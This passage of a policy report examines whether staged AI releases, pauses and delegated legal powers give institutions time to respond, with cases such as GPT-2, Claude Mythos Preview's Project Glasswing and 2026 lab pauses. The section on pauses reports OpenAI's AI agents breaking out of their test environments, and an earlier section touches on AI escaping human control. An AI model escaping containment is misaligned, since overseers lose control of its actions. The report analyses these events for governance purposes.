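| Kim's baseline | 1.00 | 2.67 | 1.51 |
| Institutions start a year earlier | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.54 |
| Institutions start six months earlier | 1.00 | 2.17 | 1.02 |
| Rollout takes half as long | 1.00 | 2.17 | 1.05 |
| Technology arrives a year later | 2.00 | 2.67 | 0.65 |
| Both happen a year later | 2.00 | 3.67 | 1.51, counted from release |

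Delaying the technology by a year has nearly the same effect as giving the institutions a year's head start. The two results, 0.65 and 0.54, differ slightly because Kim's count starts on a fixed date. With a later release, the slow early part of the technology curve falls within the counting period, while in the other scenarios much of it comes before the count starts. If the count also started a year later, the two results would be identical.

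The gain depends entirely on institutions keeping to their timetable. If they start working only when the technology is released, both curves shift a year later, the gap between them stays at 1.67 years, and the burden, counted from release, is again 1.51. Society gets the benefits and harms a year later and is no better prepared. If institutions use half of the extra year, they keep about half of the gain.

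This result does not depend much on the details that make Kim's percentages unreliable. Any model that measures harm by the distance between the two curves would produce the same result, because moving both curves by the same amount leaves the distance unchanged. The value of a delayed or gradual release depends on which of the two assumptions about institutions is more realistic, and the model cannot be used to determine that. The AI Act partly fits both assumptions. The EU was already working on it before ChatGPT existed, so a later release would have given the EU more time to finish, but the rules for general-purpose models were largely a reaction to models already on the market.

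## Does gradual release buy enough time?

Gradual release has given some software companies enough time to repair their own products, and journals enough time to write a rule. It has rarely given legislatures or standards bodies enough. The argument that it does rests on four premises:

1. Exposure to a new capability makes its harms visible.
2. Visible harms get institutions to start work.
3. Institutions finish that work before the next harmful step is openly available.
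4. What they have built still helps against that step.

All four conditions have to hold. An institution that notices a harm within a week but needs three years to act gains little from the earlier release of a weaker model, unless the stronger one follows years later.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

How long institutions have to prepare depends on what Helen Toner calls the adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee that AI will give attackers some new ability, and it ends when that ability is widely available.

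Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* presents the buffer as an alternative to permanently keeping dangerous models from people who would misuse them. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed doing that by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner is open to all three measures but thinks permanently denying access is the wrong goal because of how costs change.

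The best model gets more expensive to train every year. But once somebody has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly, because researchers find more efficient training methods and chips improve. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. If the claim is right, the cost halved about every seven months (24 / log<sub>2</sub>10).

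A government that wants to follow the most advanced models, which Toner calls a frontier target, can watch the few companies with enormous data centres. Stopping novices from getting help with smallpox means controlling a fixed capability, which more people can afford each year. Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of it. In AI, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end laptop a couple of years later. Permanent restrictions would therefore have to become more and more intrusive while becoming less effective.

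Toner does not conclude that open release is harmless. She criticises opponents of restriction who end their argument here, because the danger remains.

The buffer is the time between a clear forecast of a capability and its wide availability. Developers and governments can lengthen it through limited delays to wide availability, such as the existing practice of keeping the best models private for a while. Researchers can also lengthen it by making clear forecasts earlier, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps towards a biological weapon. Better forecasting does not require anyone to withhold a model. When Toner wrote, she thought the forecast for models helping novices make known pathogens was already clear, so the buffer for that capability had begun.

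Toner's suggestions for using the time include helping power companies and other critical services rework their security, building defensive software on the best models, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as illustrations and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

She also warns that the buffer may be too short. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Someone might also find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

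### What institutions can do in that time

Bernardi and colleagues group possible responses by where they interrupt the path from an available model to serious damage. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or riskier. Defence prevents attempts that still happen from succeeding. Remedy limits the damage after an attempt has succeeded.

Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who writes phishing emails to get into an arms manufacturer's computers. The company can avoid attacks by hiding its employees' contact details, and defend against them by training staff and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. It can also prepare a remedy by keeping some false documents on its servers, so that whoever buys the stolen files cannot rely on them. For election fakes, avoidance includes criminal penalties, defence includes tools for checking where a recording came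 from, and remedies include a new vote in extreme cases. Bernardi and colleagues do not claim that each measure's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

The distinction affects response speed because different institutions control each kind of measure. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal penalties are an avoidance measure and its 48-hour removal rule is mostly a remedy, and Congress had to pass both. A hospital can buy a backup generator, and a bank can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, without waiting for a law.

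Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a three-step cycle, and they call a society resilient if it is good at carrying it out. Society first identifies and assesses a risk. It then finds and compares possible responses. Finally, it carries out the best ones and measures whether they work, and it uses those measurements in the next assessment.

Gradual release mainly helps with the assessment, which can also draw on other information. Developers can report how much computing power they plan to use before training a model, test the model before release, and publish figures on how customers use it. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, expected AI to become good at finding software flaws and invested in protecting infrastructure before such tools were widespread. Bernardi and colleagues still recommend staged release for the most advanced models, to give people more time.

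### Do people notice the harm, and act?

Releasing AI tools to the public has made many harms visible quickly. Users of 4chan posted fake celebrity recordings within days of ElevenLabs' launch, and opposing lawyers and judges find invented citations because checking is their job. But other harms stay hidden. Few scientists disclose that they used AI, and a rare catastrophic attack may come without warning. Bernardi and colleagues point out that AI's part in causing a harm is often indirect and diffuse, which makes it harder to detect than the effect of smoking, for example.

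Publishing a model's weights makes misuse harder for the developer to see. A company that hosts its model can notice that a customer is writing thousands of phishing emails. According to AISI, developers of open models lose this ability permanently, because people can run copies on private systems that nobody monitors. They have to learn about misuse from victims and journalists. Open weights do let outside researchers learn more, and some of AISI's own safety research requires them.

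Institutions do not always act on problems they know about. Congress knew about sexual deepfakes in 2018 but passed nothing against them until 2025. Bernardi and colleagues mention that society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its effects. They name three common obstacles: too few people share an understanding of the problem, the responsible bodies lack staff or money, and countries fail to coordinate.

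A government that does act may act erratically. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how the Trump administration reacted to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability that Anthropic announced in April 2026. In early June the White House issued an executive order under which developers could voluntarily share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later, the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that after the next shock, an unprepared government will only be able to crack down or resign itself to the consequences.

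Other responses to Mythos were quick and more orderly. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to collect reports of software flaws and speed up repairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* counts at least five industry projects with similar aims that companies and foundations announced between May and July. A demonstrated ability and many bug reports prompted these responses, so institutions can start work without the public first getting access to a dangerous model.

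### Which responses were in time?

In three synthetic media cases, an open model appeared five to eight months after the first widely available closed tool. In cyber, AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months from its tests of general models, and describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. The table compares these lags with some institutional response times, measured both from the event that prompted the response and from the release of the first tool that made the problem common.

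| Response | Months from the prompting event | Months from the first widely available tool |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature*'s rule on AI authors | 2 (ChatGPT's release) | 2 (ChatGPT) |
| US ruling on cloned voices | 0.6 (fake Biden calls) | 12 (ElevenLabs) |
| EU code on marking AI content | 7 (start of drafting) | 46 (Stable Diffusion) |
| EU ban on AI-made intimate images | 11 (Grok scandal) | 52 (Stable Diffusion) |
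| TAKE IT DOWN Act, signature | 11 (bill's introduction) | 33 (Stable Diffusion) |
| American Bar Association's opinion on AI | 13 (penalty in *Mata v. Avianca*) | 20 (ChatGPT) |

Only *Nature*'s rule took less than eight months on both counts. The American ruling on cloned voices was the fastest legal response, but it came about five months after the release of XTTS, an open model that could clone voices. The buffer was also shorter than these dates suggest, because ElevenLabs' website already let almost anyone clone a voice with its closed model. A closed model buys time only if its developer controls who uses it and for what.

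The open-model lag is also a strict test, since under the argument for gradual release, institutions have until the *next* harmful step is openly available. In synthetic media, they had 13 months from Stable Diffusion to an open model that could clone voices, and four months from ElevenLabs to the face-swapping program roop. They had 19 months from roop to an open model that could make realistic short videos, and 16 months from the first closed tools for making such videos to an open model that could make the people in them speak.

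The EU's ban and the TAKE IT DOWN Act would each have fitted into three of these four intervals, and the bar association's opinion into at least two, if the count starts with the events that prompted them. None of the three would have fitted into any interval if it starts with the first widely available tool. Starting with the tool is the fairer test, because supporters expect gradual release to get institutions started as well as to give them time to finish. The European standard EN 18286 took 41 months even from the Commission's request, which is longer than any of the four intervals. The intervals are a little unfair to specialised institutions, because a body concerned only with voices could ignore face swaps. But for legislatures and formal standards bodies, the timing premise fails by a wide margin when the count starts with the tool.

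Defenses that arrive too late for one release may still help against later ones. Once a programmer has repaired a software flaw, no future model can exploit it, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers forgeries regardless of which tool made them. Detectors are the main exception, because they often lose accuracy when a generator works in a new way.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over almost nine months. It announced the model on 14 February 2019 and published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full 1.5-billion version on 5 November.

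OpenAI and outside researchers used the time to study the model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible the model's fake news articles were. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, only slightly higher. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the smaller versions.

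These were useful findings about one model, but they gave legislators and schools almost nothing to respond to. The delay also did not keep the capability from the public for long. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Anyone could download a similar model about six months after OpenAI's announcement and more than two months before OpenAI published its own.

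The progress on detection did not last. OpenAI's 2023 classifier did far worse than its earlier GPT-2 detector, though on a harder test that included newer models. It is hard to tell whether OpenAI was too cautious in 2019, because the absence of misuse may only mean that GPT-2 wrote too poorly to be worth misusing.

### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to defenders without releasing it to the public. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) reported more than 40 participants, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the programmer Willison (2026)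 thought the restriction necessary, given Anthropic's claim that the software industry needed time to prepare. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Companies that repaired their own code made fast progress. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published six weeks after the launch, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into its latest release.

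Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. Anthropic scanned it separately and paid outside firms to check the results before reporting them. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

The picture was similar in November. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running tally, which on 2 November stood as follows:

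| Stage | Flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The rows are not strictly successive, because Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without an outside check. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. That share will probably rise, since many of the reports were recent. But most candidate flaws had not reached a maintainer, because people have to check them first.

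The security company VulnCheck is more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded just 15 more fixes. The ledger and the tally evidently count fixes differently, but in both, discovery is far ahead of repair. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that neither includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly patch in their own products, which may be the most successful part of the project.

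A patch also protects nobody until people install it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a serious Linux flaw that an Anthropic employee had reported. Linux developers released a four-line fix in mid-October, but two of the main Linux distributions, Ubuntu and Red Hat, were still vulnerable on 31 October. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers reachable through the affected feature and noticed somebody scanning the internet, apparently for the flaw.

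A second company reached comparable ability almost at once. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. AISI dates both models to April. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos was ever better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, withholding it achieved less than Anthropic claims. AISI's tests are evidence against his view, because they showed one of the largest jumps AISI had seen. But he is right to complain that outsiders cannot check much of Anthropic's data.

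Open models took longer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest levels of a test on writing attacks but helped with the easier ones without refusing. Epoch AI estimated in October that open models lag by six to seven months. At that lag, an open model as good as Mythos Preview would arrive in October or November 2026. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models that good within six to 12 months, which would be slightly later.

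Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggested in July that a few weeks' lead may have been all that defenders needed. That is plausible for Mozilla, but too optimistic for open-source software, where about seven in eight reported flaws were still unpatched after almost seven months. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have assigned 20,000 engineers to help through a project called Lightwell, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* reports that it has repaired more than 400 flaws since June. Even if every company repaired that many, a long queue of unpatched flaws would remain.

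### For and against early exposure

Supporters of early release reply that withholding a model also delays what institutions can learn from it. If an institution starts work only when it sees a harm, releasing the model a year later also delays the institution's response by a year. So slow institutions have the most to gain from an early start.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is a good example for supporters of gradual release. It became law 33 months after Stable Diffusion was released and just before Veo 3. If Veo 3 had been people's first encounter with convincing, easily made fakes, and Congress had still needed 33 months, the Act would have come in early 2028. But Congress might have moved faster after a bigger shock, and it had known about cruder deepfakes since 2018.

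More generally, suppose that a weak model arrives *s* months before a strong one and that the response takes *L* months from the weak model's release. People face the strong model unprotected for *L* − *s* months instead of *L*. A 33-month response is ready when the strong model arrives if the models are 33 months apart, but it is 29 months late if they are four months apart. The time between steps therefore matters as much as their size, and a developer who releases many small improvements in quick succession gives a legislature very little extra time.

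Critics answer that people get hurt while institutions are still learning. Schoolchildren in several states became victims during those 33 months, and a law passed afterwards could not undo that. If the developer has published the weights, the exposure is also permanent.

*Beyond the Binary* adds that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, because people may not discover a dangerous ability until after the model has been published and misused. It proposes several levels of openness, with developers publishing weights only when credible evidence shows that they can control the risks. But developers have no common standard for this, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Cautious companies therefore cannot guarantee that others will also release models in small steps.

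Supporters of open weights have a good argument that gradual release leaves many organisations waiting for tools they need. Project Glasswing admitted about 200 organisations, but Anthropic itself thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the most advanced cyber tools. A small hospital is unlikely to be among the first to get access. If it has somebody who can use an open model, it could run one on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone, and no developer could withdraw the model later.

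The argument that institutions learn from released models does not by itself justify publishing weights. Congress, schools and newsrooms could have learned much the same about fake images from a model that its developer hosted and could still change. The case for open weights has to rest on their other benefits, such as privacy, lower cost and independence from a few large companies.

### Restriction or resilience?

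Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think governments should put most of their effort into resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, because open models and publicly available closed ones are so close behind the best. To delay it for longer, governments would have to license new models, restrict open weights and even limit access to hosted models. If a cheaper training method then got around the restrictions, a society that had relied on them would have no other defence.

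They are wary of measures that act before any harm has occurred, burden companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypass the normal legislative process. But they think delaying release to test models could give defenders more time, if governments do the testing well.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is automated tools for finding software flaws. These tools have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone has been able to download them. Defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier changes in computer security were painful, and that teenagers could for a time bring down major shopping websites. They also accept that attackers do not have to wait while AI spreads slowly through ordinary organisations. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security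 tests at schools, hospitals and power grids, reward experts who report flaws, and screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully.

The main weakness of this plan is that resilience also takes a long time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have neglected it, since it requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. A defence that takes three years to build will not be ready in six months, with or without a six-month restriction.

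Biological threats are the hardest case. As Leicht and Phillips-Robins explain, a company can patch its software within weeks, but vaccines, disease monitoring and equipment stockpiles take far longer to prepare. A short delay between a dangerous model and its open equivalent would do little to help a country that had not already started preparing.

Restrictions may also outlast their purpose. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects each new scare to leave behind a little more government control, starting with open models. American officials accepted the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because classifiers blocked dangerous requests, a safeguard that users of an open model could remove. Leicht would accept more misuse in exchange for wider access but thinks governments will not. He therefore wants intelligence agencies to share the power to decide with Congress, civilian agencies and independent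 testers.

Toner and the Knight Institute essay disagree less than one might expect from the argument over open models. Both reject permanent restriction, see some value in a short delay, and consider it much more important to use the time well. Project Glasswing supports the last point. Mozilla and the volunteer maintainers had the same months before an open equivalent was likely to appear, but Mozilla was better able to use them because it had paid engineers and could ship its own repairs.

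## Can institutions start earlier, or capability growth be slowed?

Legislators have sometimes saved years by giving an agency powers before a new harm appeared. AI developers have gained much less time by slowing down. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 lasted from 11 days to about six weeks, and the companies used them mainly to secure their own systems.

### Triggers and delegated powers

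A rule can apply to technology that does not exist yet if it contains a trigger, a measurable event that brings its duties into effect. Under the EU AI Act, once a model's training compute passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations, its developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and extra duties follow without a new law. It is hard to choose a trigger that will still track the danger a few years later. The EU threshold misses any capability that models gain by using more compute while they answer.

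The final text of the Act lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, although Reuel and Undheim criticised the Act for fixing the threshold without a way to update it. Parliament or the member states' governments can veto a delegated act within three months, or six if they ask for more time, but they do not have to negotiate a new law. The Commission can also impose the duties on a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. An update could therefore take months, whereas the Act took more than three years.

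American drug law has a longer record of delegation. Chemists can alter a banned molecule slightly to get around the ban, much as a new image generator can produce images that existing detectors miss. Since the 1980s, the attorney general has been able to ban a new drug temporarily after 30 days' notice. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power to ban a whole class of substances related to the opioid fentanyl. Congress first extended the ban two years later and made it permanent only in July 2025. Critics objected that it also covered harmless substances and made research harder.

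The 18-day ruling on cloned voices was also fast because the FCC already had the power it needed. Reuel and Undheim want AI laws to grant more of this kind of power in advance. They propose standing committees inside government, with permanent officials and invited outside experts. A shortened approval process could make the committees' recommendations binding, and the committees would lead scheduled revisions of the law.

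A review clause is a weaker version of this, requiring somebody to check by a certain date whether a law needs changing. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to review its lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. But the EU's ban on AI-made intimate images came from a bill that happened to be open, not from the yearly review.

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This may help legislators act sooner, because an imperfect law is easier to accept if it will expire. But an expiry date does not guarantee that legislators will seriously reconsider the law. Sixteen surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent.

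Legislatures can also save time by copying from each other's laws. In 2025 California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. By July 2026 state legislatures had passed 14 more such laws, most of which built on those two (Babwah Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*).

### Testing bodies

The UK shows how much time a permanent testing body can save. The government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and in November turned it into what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute published its first test results in May 2024, about 13 months after the taskforce began. When Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, AISI published a comparison with older closed models within seven weeks. At the UK's original speed, a government that began hiring testers on the day of that release would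 have its first results in July 2027. It could probably be faster today, since AISI publishes some of its testing software.

AISI shortens the time it takes to learn what a model can do, but it tests unreleased models only with developers' permission and cannot order them to act on the results. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published proposals for AI rules by July 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an Anthropic co-founder as saying that everyone at the frontier now agrees on outside testing. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the major companies already test their models before release, and doubts that tests and audits will be backed by any enforcement.

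Leicht and Phillips-Robins think that a government without testers will make worse decisions in a crisis. It will deal with whatever risk it happens to hear about, and intelligence agencies may take over because civilian agencies lack the expertise. They want CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, to expand its team and develop tests for open models now. Testers would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards. Without this preparation, they fear that frightened officials will ban open models.

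### Three lags

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* divides governance lag into three parts. The paper is mostly about how robots and other AI systems with physical bodies affect work.

| Lag | Starts with | Ends with | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | A change in how companies use the machines | Reliable data on it | Regular, standardised reports from large users and suppliers |
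| Institutional | A verified sign of a problem | A substantive response | Duties for each company according to what it controls, and automatic triggers |
| Distributive | Measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment | Support that reaches the workers | Funds that employers or a levy on deployment pay for |

The paper illustrates the triggers with a warehouse company that brings in mobile robots. A review would start if the robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. It would also start if one platform controlled more than half of the automated work in a regional market. Crossing a threshold could lead to advance notice for workers, retraining that the company helps pay for, or a faster competition review. Until companies file proper reports, governments would have to use rough signs such as investment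 announcements and notices of job cuts.

These proposals are untested. The paper calls its thresholds illustrative and leaves pilot projects to future work. It also acknowledges that companies may manipulate the figures they report, and suggests outside checks and regular changes to the thresholds.

The division into lags is still useful for harms that don't involve robots, because it shows which remedy might help. The observational lag for sexual deepfakes was short, since Congress knew about them by 2018, but it then took more than six years to pass a law. Better reporting would have shortened that delay only a little. AI use in scientific papers is the opposite case, since leading journals had rules within months but can rarely tell who breaks them.

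Reporting duties also work only if somebody has the information to report. A warehouse company can report how many robots it runs, but nobody knows how many people use an open image generator at home. For open models, a trigger would have to rely on signs of harm, such as complaints from victims, so it would come later.

### Has AI made governments faster?

AI has saved governments some staff time, but this may not have led to earlier decisions. In May 2025 the UK government reported the first live use of Consult, an AI tool that sorts replies to public consultations by theme. It processed more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures and, according to the government, found nearly the same themes as officials did. The government estimated that the tool could save 75,000 days of work a year, but officials who finish their analysis early may still have to wait for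 a minister's decision or a vote.

The United Arab Emirates said in 2025 that it expected AI to make lawmaking 70% faster. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, had already passed an ordinance on stolen water meters that ChatGPT drafted within seconds. The councillor who proposed it told his colleagues about ChatGPT's role only after the vote.

Writing the text was rarely the slow part of the responses described in earlier sections. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law 11 months after its sponsor introduced a finished bill. The American committee on AI evidence left its draft open for comment for six months. A program can summarise the comments in an hour, but people still need time to read the draft and reply.

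In Project Glasswing, Claude models found software flaws much faster than people could check and repair them. An enforcement agency that used AI to search for illegal images would probably end up with a similar backlog of suspected cases.

### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), though Willison gives 1,324. The letter asks Washington to help create, with other countries, the technical means and rules for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories want to be able to slow down later and think the world currently lacks the means to do so (Fortune, 2026). They do not ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination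 to pace automated research*).

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) noted that only the first step committed Anthropic to act on its own. OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. According to thezvi, the companies have not fully kept the promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

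Governments were less receptive. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with proposals for Congress. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He wants laws that require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. He also wants a limit on how fast AI can improve itself and a way to control the pace of the most capable models.

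The limit on self-improvement would begin as a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI's leaders replied within hours by proposing a flexible ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026).

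### How long did the pauses last?

| Pause | Length | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Smaller training runs, evaluations, work on products |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days, until 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Security tests by teams of AI agents |
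| Anthropic, from November 2026 | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next flagship model | Smaller-scale research |

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous dataset. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for successful attempts at tasks. Both OpenAI pauses followed incidents in which its AI agents got out of their test environments. In August OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Anthropic's delay was a precaution, according to Lotz, and the company says it will extend it if necessary.

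Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is very little time for a legislature. It is about a fifth of the time the EU needed for its code on marking AI content, and about 4% of the 33 months between Stable Diffusion's release and the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Few of the responses in earlier sections took six weeks or less. Two that did were the ruling on cloned voices and New York City's school ban on ChatGPT, which the city later dropped. Even if Amodei's waiting period delayed every new model by the full 90 days, the delays would take 11 generations to add up to 33 months.

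Delaying Google's Veo 3 by six weeks would have made little difference. It came out a year before the TAKE IT DOWN Act obliged platforms to remove images, so its victims would still have gone about ten and a half months before platforms had that duty. The effect on capability is also small. If the time horizon of a company's models doubles every four months, a six-week delay makes it about a fifth shorter at any later date, assuming the company never catches up.

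The calculations with Kim's model showed that a longer delay would help more if institutions kept to their old timetable. But institutions can only plan around a delay they know about. OpenAI announced its two-week August pause after it had ended, and revealed on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier.

The companies did little for other institutions during these weeks. In August OpenAI increased its monitoring and isolated its test environments more strictly, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September its agents tried to break out of those environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in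 the year but had not verified the company's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Outsiders did get some benefit. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and its developers released updated versions.

Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. UA.News reports that it also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, to make their weights harder to steal. A thief who published the weights would turn a closed model into an open one without warning. Better security makes that less likely, but it does not help parliaments pass laws faster.

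Another of Anthropic's measures, a pause in releases, could matter more to institutions because it directly postpones the public's exposure to new models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on a partisan website, reports that Anthropic has stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it gets better at detecting misuse. Lotz also mentions paused launches. The pause seems to have no fixed end date.

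### Wrong targets, unelected regulators and rivals who keep going

Legislators who write rules early may aim at the wrong harm. The EU's first draft of the AI Act did not define general-purpose AI. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by algorithms in 2024 and cut it back significantly in 2026, according to Babwah Brennen. Supporters of delegation can reply that powers and testing bodies depend less than rules do on an accurate forecast. But even a broad power needs suitable wording, and it is hard to find a term that covers dangerous AI models as broadly as "artificial" covered cloned voices.

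Delegation also moves decisions away from elected politicians. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains in the Freedom Bunker article that Amodei's plan for controlling AI includes no plan for controlling the regulator, and that large companies would end up writing the rules. Reuel and Undheim acknowledge the risk of regulatory capture, and add that quick revisions can be shallow and leave businesses unsure what the law requires. They suggest fixed periods for deeper analysis and public consultation, which would use some of the time saved.

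The economist Alex Tabarrok is less worried about capture. According to UA.News' Chinese-language article *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, he thinks companies capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, and lose influence once the public cares about an issue. Legislators can also keep a veto, as in the AI Act, or let delegated powers expire. American courts are a further check. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so Congress has to say plainly what it is delegating.

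A more basic weakness of voluntary pauses is that they do not bind other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which every company might prefer a general slowdown, but any company that slowed down alone would be at a disadvantage. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its next one.

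*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways developers could pause when tests find dangerous capabilities. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves when to pause, or use the same auditor and all pause if any model fails. In the fourth version, the law requires both the tests and the pause. The 2026 pauses were closest to the first version, but incidents and general caution prompted them, and there was no agreed test.

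Agreements between competitors can also break antitrust law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises companies on this risk, and Amodei wants the government to grant an exemption. A law would solve both problems within the United States. The federal government showed in June that it can hold models back when it restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

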